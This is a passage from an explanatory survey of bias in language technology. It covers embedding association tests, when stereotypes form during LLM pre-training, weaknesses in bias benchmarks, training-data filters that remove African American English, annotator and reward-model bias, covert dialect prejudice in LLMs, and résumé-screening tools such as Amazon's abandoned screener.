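s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with A − mean cosine of w with B

To compare two sets of target words, X and Y, the test takes the difference between their average associations and divides it by the standard deviation across all the target words:

effect size = [mean s for X − mean s for Y] / standard deviation of s for X and Y together

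Suppose "nurse" has an association of 0.20 and "librarian" 0.10, while "engineer" has −0.15 and "carpenter" −0.25. The averages of the two pairs are 0.15 and −0.20, which differ by 0.35. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of the four values, 0.182, gives an effect size of 1.92. The maximum possible effect size for two sets of equal size is 2.

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe, an embedding its developers had trained on 840 billion words and word-pieces from the web. The table shows three of the gender results beside the effect sizes from human studies.

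| Association | People | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with the arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male words with science, female words with the arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The figures in the two columns agree in direction, but their sizes are not comparable because the human figures describe variation among people, while the embedding figures describe variation among a few dozen words.

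The embedding also placed European American names closer to pleasant words than it placed African American names. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found the same with larger word lists, but no clear difference in how male and female names were associated with positive or negative emotion. Caliskan and colleagues found every effect again when they repeated their tests on a word2vec embedding of news articles.

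Bolukbasi and colleagues independently studied the same news embedding. They ranked occupations along a line from "she" to "he" and found "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" at one end and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the other. Subtracting one word's numbers from another's also solves analogies, such as man is to king as woman is to queen. The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", which gave the paper its title. Professional journalists wrote much of the embedding's training text, so careful writing evidently does not keep such associations out.

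These results are good evidence that the associations come from text. Word2vec and GloVe start from random numbers, and nothing in either algorithm refers to gender or race, so which names end up near "pleasant" must depend on the text. The direction of an association comes from the text, although the choice of algorithm can affect its strength.

### When an association is accurate

Some of the associations closely match the real world. For 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between each word's association with female words and the percentage of women in that job in 2015 American labour statistics. For 50 first names that both sexes use, the correlation with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 census was 0.84. By the definitions used here, the occupation result is historical bias, because the text reflects a real division of labour.

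A correlation of 0.90 does not rule out exaggeration, because correlation measures only how closely the points follow a straight line. It would be the same if every association were twice as strong. The results on names and pleasantness also cannot be defended as accurate, since no census could show that one group's names are more pleasant. A simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how positive each word is would give a review a lower score if an actor had an African American name.

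Whether an accurate association does harm depends on what a system uses it for. Caliskan and colleagues compare two uses of the occupation results. A historian studying whether men or women mostly held the jobs in old advertisements needs this information. An employer judging an applicant should not use it, because the share of women among engineers is not evidence of whether a particular woman is a good engineer. Bolukbasi and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case in which two students' web pages are identical except for the names John and Mary. A search engine that uses the embedding would rank John's page higher for a query about computer science.

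A translation system may have to supply a fact that the original leaves out. Turkish uses the pronoun "o" for both "he" and "she". In 2016, Google Translate turned "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." When Caliskan and colleagues tried the 50 occupations, most came out as "he" and about a quarter as "she", and each occupation's gender association in the embedding almost perfectly predicted its pronoun. A system that always picks the likelier pronoun exaggerates the majority, much as Zhao and colleagues' image model exaggerated the share of women among cooks. Readers also can't tell from the translation that the pronoun is a guess. These results apply to the 2016 version of Google Translate, not the current one.

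Pronoun resolution is the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, and the sentence often contains enough evidence to do this. The WinoBias test set includes the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", along with a version that has "she". The pronoun refers to the physician in both versions, because being overwhelmed with clients is a reason to hire someone. A system that picks the secretary in the "she" version is following a gender stereotype about the two jobs instead of the evidence in the sentence.

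Real employment figures would not justify that mistake. Suppose that 95% of secretaries and 40% of physicians are women, and that the rest of the sentence makes the physician 20 times as likely as the secretary to be the one overwhelmed. The pronoun "she" favours the secretary by 95 to 40, or about 2.4 to 1, so the physician is still more than eight times as likely. A system with accurate employment statistics can therefore still pick the wrong person because it gives those statistics too much weight.

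### Following stereotypes through training

Word2vec and GloVe give a word the same numbers wherever it appears, while a modern language model recalculates them for each context. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model of the modern kind only on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and George Eliot, and looked for social themes inside it. They separated the model's internal activity into simpler components and checked which ones responded to 665 short prompts about 11 themes, such as marriage, wealth and duty. Gender and kinship were the most stable themes across the model's layers. This fits the content of the novels, but without a second model trained on other books, we can't tell how much of this pattern is specific to these novels.

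In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined when such patterns form by testing more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The main series came from OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Other checkpoints came from Pythia, an older family, and from a set of models that differ only in their training text.

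They relied mainly on two benchmarks. CrowS-Pairs pairs sentences such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" with the same sentence about young people. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes the other, StereoSet, as a widely used test that offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless version of each statement. Each benchmark's score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its counterpart, after adjusting for length. A score of 50% is supposed to be neutral.

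The next table shows how the smallest OLMo 2 model's CrowS-Pairs score changed. Mid-training is a shorter stage between pre-training and post-training that uses selected text.

| Point in training | CrowS-Pairs score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% |
| 0.5% of the way through pre-training | 54.9% |
| 6.8% of the way through pre-training | 58.1% |
| End of pre-training | 59.7% |
| End of mid-training | 59.8% |
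| End of post-training | 59.7% |

The score rose by 12 points in the first 130,000 steps, which are 6.82% of pre-training, and by less than 2 points in the rest. The model's general ability to predict text also improved fastest early. Yahia and colleagues suggest that the two coincide because stereotypes are frequent word patterns, and a model learns frequent patterns first.

The total score stayed flat during post-training, but the same model's gender score rose from 62.2% to 65.6% and its race score fell from 60.0% to 56.3%. These are changes of 11 sentence pairs out of 320 and 19 out of 508, so neither is very reliable.

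Yahia and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to connect the scores with the training text. For a pair such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", they counted how often "Italy" appears within 40 words of each adjective in a sample of the model's training text. They then subtracted the PMI of the anti-stereotyped word from that of the stereotyped one. The model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence when the text linked the group more strongly with the stereotyped word. This correlation was absent before training, became consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards on both benchmarks, and remained after post-training.

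The correlation controls for sentence length and word frequency, so it isn't simply a preference for familiar words. But the analysis used unaltered text, and words that appear near "Italy" may differ from other words in ways it did not measure. A direct test would be to change how often particular words appear together, retrain the model, and check whether its preferences change accordingly.

Yahia and colleagues also scrambled the numbers that represent a group, such as "Italy", inside trained models, then restored the original activity at one place at a time to see which places brought back the preference for the stereotype. In small versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, these places were much the same before and after post-training. Copying activity from the model before post-training into the post-trained model restored the preference about as well as using the post-trained model's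 own activity. These experiments give causal evidence about where a model stores an association, but they do not show which text it came from.

### Changing the text and retraining

The strongest evidence about the effect of training data comes from 25 models with 1 billion parameters each. Their developers gave every model the same design, trained each on 100 billion words and word-pieces, and changed only the mixture of text. Any difference between two models must therefore come from the text or from chance.

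Chance can affect bias scores. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten smaller Pythia models trained on the same text with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. The models' CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%. Their scores in the physical appearance category, which has only 72 pairs, differed by as much as 19 points. The researchers ran each of the 25 text mixtures only once, so a shift of a point or two could easily be noise.

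Removing Reddit, a likely source of bias, from the training data barely changed the overall scores. CrowS-Pairs went from 56.2% to 56.3% and StereoSet from 61.0% to 60.4%, with a margin of error of about two points on each. Gender scores moved closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but race scores moved in opposite directions. If Reddit were a major source of racial stereotypes in these models, both race scores should have fallen. Reddit could still contribute to them, however, because the same associations may be common in the rest of the web text, which replaced it.

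Mixing two collections, Dolma and DCLM-Baseline, also had no simple effect on the StereoSet score. A model trained only on Dolma scored 61.0% and one trained only on DCLM-Baseline scored 61.9%, but one trained on a mixture with three-quarters DCLM-Baseline scored 63.5%.

Strict filtering produced the largest change. When developers kept only the 10% of DCLM-Baseline that a program rated as most educational, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.2% to 55.4%, and keeping only the top 3% lowered it to 52.0%. This seven-point drop is larger than the range across the ten seeds, so the choice of text very probably mattered. On StereoSet, however, the stricter filter lowered the score by only two points. A different quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Developers therefore can't assume that text a filter rates as better will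 contain fewer stereotypes, and filters also affect whose writing stays in the data.

The largest model in the study has 13 billion parameters, and the retraining comparisons used models with only 1 billion. The leading commercial systems are far larger, and the experiments can't show whether models of that size would need less text to learn rare counterexamples or would learn stereotypes in more detail.

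Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective correction has to happen during pre-training, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They measured which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, not the text a chatbot writes for users. Post-training could teach a chatbot not to act on a stereotype even if the underlying probabilities stay the same. The researchers also tried BBQ, a question-and-answer test in which the right response is often that the text does not give enough information. But the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models strongly favoured particular answer letters whatever the question, which could have produced bias scores near zero whether or not the models were biased.

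### Problems with the benchmarks

The two main benchmarks also have faults. One StereoSet example, quoted by Yahia and colleagues, pairs the stereotyped sentence "The chess player was asian" with the anti-stereotyped sentence "The chess player was Hispanic". It is debatable whether this stereotype is harmful, and the missing capital letter could change the probabilities for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. Blodgett and colleagues catalogued problems of this kind in 2021. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) accepts their criticism that both datasets contain considerable noise, and uses data cleaned according to their guidelines.

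*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reports that crowd workers validated 80% of the examples sampled from its own dataset and 62% of those from StereoSet. The researchers had an interest in the result because they had built CrowS-Pairs, and even their figure leaves one in five of its examples in doubt. Yahia and colleagues used a version of CrowS-Pairs that other researchers had revised.

The scores before training are also a problem. An untrained model's parameters are random numbers, so it cannot hold stereotypes and should score about 50%. Before training, however, OLMo 2 scored 46% overall, 57% on gender and 21% on religion. This is probably because an untrained model gives every word-piece roughly the same probability, so its score depends on how the software splits the names of groups into pieces.

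By the end of pre-training, the religion score had risen 22 points to 43%. If 50% is neutral, as supposed, the model leans against religious stereotypes, even though it moved towards them during training. Changes during training are therefore easier to interpret than the distance from 50%, so the finding about early learning is more reliable than any claim about how biased the finished model is.

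Even a flawless benchmark might not predict how a system treats people. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this with word embeddings. They made the embeddings more or less stereotyped, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by adjusting the words' positions in the embedding after training. They then used these embeddings to build systems for pronoun resolution and hate speech detection in English and Spanish. If the association test of Caliskan and colleagues predicted how such systems behave, those with more stereotyped embeddings should have treated groups more unequally.

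Across hundreds of models, there was no reliable relationship. The clearest correlation, in pronoun resolution with word2vec, was moderate. It disappeared with another embedding method, fastText, and was negative in some other conditions. Two hate speech detectors had opposite biases before anyone had altered their embeddings. The fastText version's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, while the word2vec version's was 4 points lower. Both embeddings came from the same tweets, so the training text alone did not determine which group got the worse service.

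Part of the mismatch may come from comparing different stereotypes. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, note that one of the association tests concerned mathematics and the arts, while the pronoun test concerned jobs. They repeated the experiment with words taken from the data that tested each finished system. The correlation was then moderate to high for some measures of bias in the finished systems but still weak or absent for others, so mismatched stereotypes cannot be the whole explanation. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also found that the correlation depended on the data. An internal measure that had correlated strongly with a system's behaviour explained only 2.5% of the variation when the researchers calculated it on a different dataset.

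An association test can therefore be informative when it closely matches the task, as when job stereotypes lead a system to misread pronouns in sentences about jobs. It is poor evidence about other tasks. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet test different models in a different way, so these experiments don't prove that those tests fail too. Still, a score of 60% on either may not predict how a hiring tool will treat women. To find that out, an investigator has to give the tool applications and compare its decisions.

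## Which text is kept and who labels it

Before training a language model, developers collect a bulk copy of web pages, called a crawl, and discard most of it using automatic filters meant to keep clean, well-written text. These filters can cause representation bias by removing some people's writing. After pre-training, people rate possible answers, and their ratings shape how the model responds to users. The ratings can cause label bias by recording the raters' prejudices.

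Much of the research concerns African American English, which many but not all Black Americans speak. It has consistent grammatical rules. For example, "He be driving" means that he drives habitually.

### What the filters remove

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, an English corpus made from an April 2019 web crawl. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses from the corpus, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. Nigeria has tens of millions of English speakers but hosted only about 27 of the addresses, 0.03% as many as the United States. The gap in authorship is probably smaller, since a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia.

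C4 kept only crawled pages that language detection software rated at least 99% likely to be in English. This filter could remove a blog post written in African American English, but Dodge and colleagues did not measure whose writing it removed. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists unreliable language detection among the reasons minority dialects and smaller languages drop out of training data.

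C4's developers also deleted lines with fewer than three words or no final punctuation, and pages with fewer than five sentences. Together with other cleaning, such as removing duplicates, these rules cut the corpus from 1.1 billion pages to 395 million. The audit did not break down these losses by dialect either, although they were more than 20 times as large as the losses at the next step. Removing duplicates might raise the share of minority writing, because widely copied news stories and legal notices would lose the most copies, but the audit did not test this.

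The developers then removed another 30 million pages that contained any word from a blocklist first drawn up to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic and found that only 31% were in mainly sexual categories. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics. In a small sample they read by hand, 22% of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were not offensive or sexual.

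They then estimated each page's dialect, using a program trained on 60 million tweets and census data on race in the places where the tweets were posted. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages the program classified as African American English and 32% of those it linked with Hispanic writers, but only 6.2% of those it linked with white writers. The program classified 0.07% of the pages in the finished corpus as African American English.

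### What counts as good writing

Many developers also use a quality classifier, which scores how closely a page resembles text they already trust. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier OpenAI described for GPT-3. They trained it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from ordinary crawled pages, and a page's score is its probability of belonging to the first group.

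They ran the classifier on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, then compared each school's average score with data about its area. Schools scored higher if they were larger or in richer, more educated or more urban places. Each effect was small. Doubling local house prices raised the average score by about one percentage point, as did a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. But the effects add up, and the researchers estimated that a school in an entirely urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees, would score about 11 points higher than one in an entirely rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much.

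All these factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered more, with opinion articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than those about food. The classifier did not separate reliable from unreliable news, and it scored non-fiction higher than Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays. It measures resemblance to certain kinds of publication, and people with less access to those publications are more likely to be disadvantaged.

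### Newer corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, repeated the dialect count on 12 corpora. They classified between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as African American English in every corpus except FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered educational collection, where the share was 0.0009%.

They also checked the program behind these figures, the same one Dodge and colleagues had used. Three native speakers who had studied linguistics read 1,054 of the texts it had picked out of C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the program gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names of rappers. Real African American English may therefore be even rarer than the counts suggest, unless the program also misses a lot of it. The 42% removal rate for C4 is also uncertain, because it may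 partly reflect the removal of lyrics and keyword lists.

The surviving text also did not always represent the people it seemed to come from. The native speakers thought 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were probably not by native speakers. Some were marketing posts from company accounts that imitated the dialect.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English. This fits the earlier audits, but the test has two weaknesses. It used the same program to choose the texts, and the African American English texts were about a third shorter on average. Gururangan and colleagues found that GPT-3's quality classifier preferred longer articles, so length may account for part of the difference.

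A dialect can also appear less often in training data even when it carries no stigma. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compares how often the American and British forms in 1,813 pairs appear, including spellings such as "-ize" and "-ise". American forms were more common in all six pre-training corpora and all 21 post-training datasets. They made up 76% of the matches in the post-training data and 81% in the part that records people's preferences and safety judgements. The paper measures these shares against an even split, which is a debatable standard because the United States has far more people than Britain, although many other countries follow British conventions.

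### Who decides what is toxic

Some filters learn from texts that people have labelled, as do the systems that social media companies use to find abuse. Labellers who misjudge one group's language introduce label bias.

The best-known evidence comes from Sap and colleagues (2019), as summarised in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). They found that markers of African American English were correlated with labels such as "offensive" in widely used collections of tweets labelled for hate speech. Models they trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if the tweets were in African American English or came from people who identified as African American. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) quotes a false positive rate of up to 46% for the dialect, so a system could flag nearly half of the harmless tweets written in it.

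In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets. Each classifier flagged African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than Standard American English.

These comparisons cannot rule out a real difference in the tweets' content. Sap and colleagues therefore told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, and the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. The wording of the tweets was the same, so some of the original labels must have reflected how annotators interpreted the dialect. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) reports a similar result when annotators learned the author's race, but warns that such hints can also encourage prejudice.

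Labels also depend on who the annotators are. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that people who do not speak African American English are over-represented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where researchers often hire annotators. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic and African American English as more toxic. Scores for anti-Black language from Perspective API, a popular toxicity detector, agreed more with these annotators' ratings than with others'.

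Label bias in these detectors can cause representation bias in a language model. Deas and colleagues found that several kinds of filter, including toxicity filters, were more likely to remove African American English. If a developer uses a toxicity filter to clean a web crawl, the annotators' judgements partly determine which of the Atlanta blogger's posts the model learns from.

### Whose preferences post-training carries

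In one common form of post-training, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. Developers publish little about who makes the choices.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used software rules to rewrite the questions and answers in African American English. All 17 models picked the preferred answer less often after the change, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One question asked for a partner's phone PIN. One model correctly favoured a refusal in the original version, but favoured an answer that gave the PIN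 in the rewritten version.

It is less clear whether reward models penalise the dialect itself. On the software-written texts, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher. On 2,365 pairs in which people wrote both versions, only six did, and nine significantly favoured African American English. The software's version sometimes reads awkwardly, so the models may have penalised unnatural text more than dialect. The test also cannot show whether the lower accuracy came from the raters' preferences or from a shortage of the dialect in pre-training.

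The reward models tended to favour replies in mainstream English, even when the question was in African American English. Users may want this. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that did not write in the dialect. But chatbots still need to understand users who write in it.

### Hidden attitudes towards a dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from linguistics in which people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speaker. It uses 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".

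Researchers placed each tweet in a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of different next words. If "lazy" is more likely after the version in the dialect than after the other version, the model associates laziness with the dialect. The prompts never mentioned race. The tests covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Tests with unmatched tweets gave similar results.

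Hofmann and colleagues tested which adjectives language models associate with African American English, and compared them with those Americans had chosen to describe African Americans in surveys since 1933. The adjectives most associated with the dialect were more negative than those in any of the surveys. When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, most of the models gave adjectives more positive than any the surveys had recorded. In the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), GPT-4 described African Americans as "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant" when asked openly, but associated the dialect with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

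The models also linked African American English most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. In murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English.

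These figures are good evidence that dialect alone can change a model's judgement. They do not estimate how often a real system would change a verdict, because courts do not decide cases from tweets and the figures pool GPT-4 with much weaker models. A general bias against non-standard writing does not adequately explain the results, since texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same stereotypes to the same degree.

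Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the prejudice comes from web text, including parodies of Black speech, and that developers remove open racism but do not look for the hidden kind. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by retraining a model on different text. They compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had also been trained on human ratings. Openly expressed attitudes improved greatly, but hidden ones moved only from −1.15 to −1.03 on a scale from −2 to 2, a change that could easily be chance.

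### Tests on newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on yes-or-no questions about short texts between January and March 2026. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the same text was written in African American English.

| Question | Average change, in percentage points | Models that moved this way |
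|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the person self-disciplined? | −14.8 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the text angry? | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

The first result could be defended by saying that "professional" simply means following office conventions, but the results for intelligence and self-discipline could not. The test used only 35 pairs of texts, all written for the purpose, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but the agreement between models from nine organisations is strong evidence that the problem persisted after GPT-4. These results may not apply to models released since the test.

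In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the name in a short biography. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by 3.1 points on average. Developers may have corrected for names because auditors often test them. A hiring tool could therefore pass a test based on names and still give applicants lower scores because of how they write.

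*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reused the 2,019 tweet pairs with Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated 12 traits, such as intelligence and politeness, from 1 to 5. Their bias was generally larger when they compared the two tweets in a pair side by side than when they rated each alone, though not consistently across other versions of Llama. This matters for any system that ranks people, because ranking involves comparison.

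Telling the models which dialect they were reading made the bias worse. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found the same for German, where every model they tested gave dialect speakers more negative adjectives and treated them worse in decisions. Hofmann and colleagues had found positive attitudes when they asked openly, but they asked about African Americans as a group, while the later studies named a dialect. Post-training may have taught models to speak well of racial groups but not of dialects.

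### Unequal coverage of languages

The gaps between languages are much wider than those between kinds of English. Nayeem and Rafiei quote figures of about 93% English for GPT-3's training data and 90% for Llama 2's, although English makes up only 50–60% of web content.

Even a wealthy country's language can be scarce in training data. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* that Common Corpus, an open collection of about 2 trillion tokens (words and word-pieces), has around 8 billion tokens of Dutch, or 0.4%. Most of that Dutch text is about 140 years old. Their own collection of freely licensed web pages in eight languages is 59% English, 1.9% Dutch, 0.24% Afrikaans and 0.13% Frisian by token count.

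Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, but web crawls offered such limited and noisy coverage of it that *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) had to build its own corpus of about 90 billion tokens. C4, an English corpus, has 156 billion tokens from a single month's crawl, even after heavy filtering.

Filtering can further reduce the text available in smaller languages. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a Somali corpus whose quality filter compares each page's letter sequences with those in Somali Wikipedia. The filter gives lower scores to news stories full of Somali names. The corpus also does not cover Maay Maay, a variety that the language detection software could not handle without changes.

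Token counts show that coverage is skewed, but they don't measure the quality of answers. They can also exaggerate the disadvantage for languages with less text, because a model can apply what it learns from one language to another. Van Oort and colleagues added German and Danish text for this reason. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which native speakers of several varieties of English judged replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Replies to prompts in varieties such as Nigerian, Indian and Jamaican English contained more stereotyping and condescension than replies to standard American or British English.

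### What more data improves

A larger corpus can cover a dialect better if its filters keep text in that dialect. Dolma, a corpus of 2.5 billion documents, is about seven times the size of C4 and has 11 times as many documents that Deas and colleagues' program classified as African American English. FineWeb-Edu is about five times the size of C4 but has only 15,907 such documents, compared with C4's 280,604.

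Better coverage does not remove prejudice. In tests by Hofmann and colleagues, larger models predicted African American English more accurately but showed more hidden prejudice against its speakers. Most of the comparisons were between models trained on the same text, so this is evidence about model size more than the amount of data. Still, it shows that a system can get better at processing a dialect without judging its speakers more fairly. Adding text that mocks the dialect would train a model on the mockery as well as the words. The retraining experiments in the previous section showed that changing which text goes in can alter a model's stereotypes, but that is different from adding more of the same kind of text.

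Adding labels from the same kind of rater does not correct the raters' bias. Suppose raters wrongly call 20% of harmless tweets in African American English offensive, and 10% of harmless tweets in mainstream English. A developer's estimate of the 20% rate would usually fall within 8 points of the true value with 100 labelled harmless tweets in the dialect, and within one point with 10,000. The estimate becomes more precise, but the raters' error stays the same, and a model trained on the additional labels learns that error more reliably. Correcting it requires different raters, such as people who speak the dialect, or different instructions.

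## Recruitment screening

Employers screen job applications with two main kinds of software. One is a model that a developer trains on an employer's records. Each example is a past application, and its label is what happened next, such as a recruiter's rating or a decision to hire. The other is a general language model, which needs only instructions, such as to read a résumé and a job description and rate the fit from 1 to 5. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues) points out that a language model can recommend candidates without having seen any applications the employer rated.

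The source of a screening tool's bias tends to depend on how the tool was trained. A model trained on an employer's records can copy the preferences of that employer's managers. A language model learns its associations from web text and post-training, so it may favour or penalise groups regardless of the employer's past decisions.

### Amazon's abandoned screener

Amazon's recruiting tool is the standard example of a screener that learned from past hiring. Five anonymous people who knew the project told Reuters that an Amazon team had been working since 2014 on programs to score applicants from one to five stars (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*). The team built 500 models, each for a particular job type and location, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The training data covered ten years of applications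 to Amazon, most of them from men.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that its recruitment system was not neutral between men and women applying for technical jobs. The system marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It gave little weight to common programming skills, but favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to be neutral to "women's" and the colleges, but could not be sure that they would not discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

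The tool had other faults besides sexism. Dastin's sources said it often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random. We therefore can't tell whether Amazon would have abandoned a biased tool that otherwise worked. We also don't know whether the tool kept any woman from being hired. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

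Dastin does not report which label the models learned to predict, so the cause is uncertain. A shortage of women's résumés would not by itself make the word "women's" lower an applicant's score. If Amazon had hired 10% of the men and 10% of the women who applied, the word would have been rare but useless for predicting who got hired. It would lower the score if Amazon had hired a smaller share of women than of similar men, or if the models gave higher scores to résumés that resembled the mostly male ones in the archive. Prejudiced hiring decisions would be label bias, while scoring résumés by their resemblance to the archive would be representation bias.

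### Why deleting the gender field fails

Suppose that 500 men and 500 equally qualified women applied to a firm, and its managers hired 40% of the men and 20% of the women. The firm trains a model on these decisions without the gender column. Other details on the résumés still differ between men and women, although the managers ignored these details.

| Detail | Men with it | Women with it | Hired, with the detail | Hired, without it |
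|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "women's" | 0 | 100 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 280 of 900 (31%) |
| The word "executed" | 300 | 150 | 150 of 450 (33%) | 150 of 550 (27%) |

If the model had each applicant's gender as an input, neither "women's" nor "executed" would help it predict who got hired. Without that input, both words help because they are proxies for gender, so the model learns to lower the score for "women's" and raise it for "executed". If the firm then deletes "women's", the higher score for "executed" still disadvantages women.

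Several weak proxies can also combine to reveal gender. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and men are twice as likely as women to write "executed". If a résumé contains five independent clues of that strength, all pointing to a man, the odds that the applicant is a man are 2⁵, or 32 to 1. The model can then in effect infer the applicant's gender with about 97% probability, even though gender was never in its input.

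The bias comes from the managers' hiring decisions. If they had hired 30% of the men and 30% of the women, the same words would still reveal gender but would not predict hiring, so training would give them no weight. Deleting the gender column also makes the bias harder to find, because an employer without gender records cannot compare selection rates for men and women.

Real applications contain many clues to an applicant's race and gender. Gaebler and colleagues obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and removed names, pronouns, colleges and mentions of a spouse. Models could still infer race and gender from the rest. Removing these details also did little to change the differences between groups in GPT-3.5's recommendations. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, cite research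 in which women's résumés were more likely to contain words such as "cared" and "volunteered", and men's "repaired" and "competed". These differences correlated with hiring outcomes. Human readers may pick up the same signals, according to studies cited in *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*.

### Matched applications and the human baseline

Unequal selection rates among real applicants do not prove that a screener discriminates, because the groups may differ in qualifications. The gap between groups can also depend heavily on the rating required to pass. When Gaebler and colleagues counted only GPT-3.5's top rating of 5 as a pass, Black and Hispanic teaching applicants passed more often than white ones, although the estimates were imprecise. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants passed more often, and with a cut-off of 3 the rates were nearly equal.

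A correspondence audit avoids the problem of unequal qualifications. Researchers send applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually a name. Any systematic difference in the responses must come from the signal.

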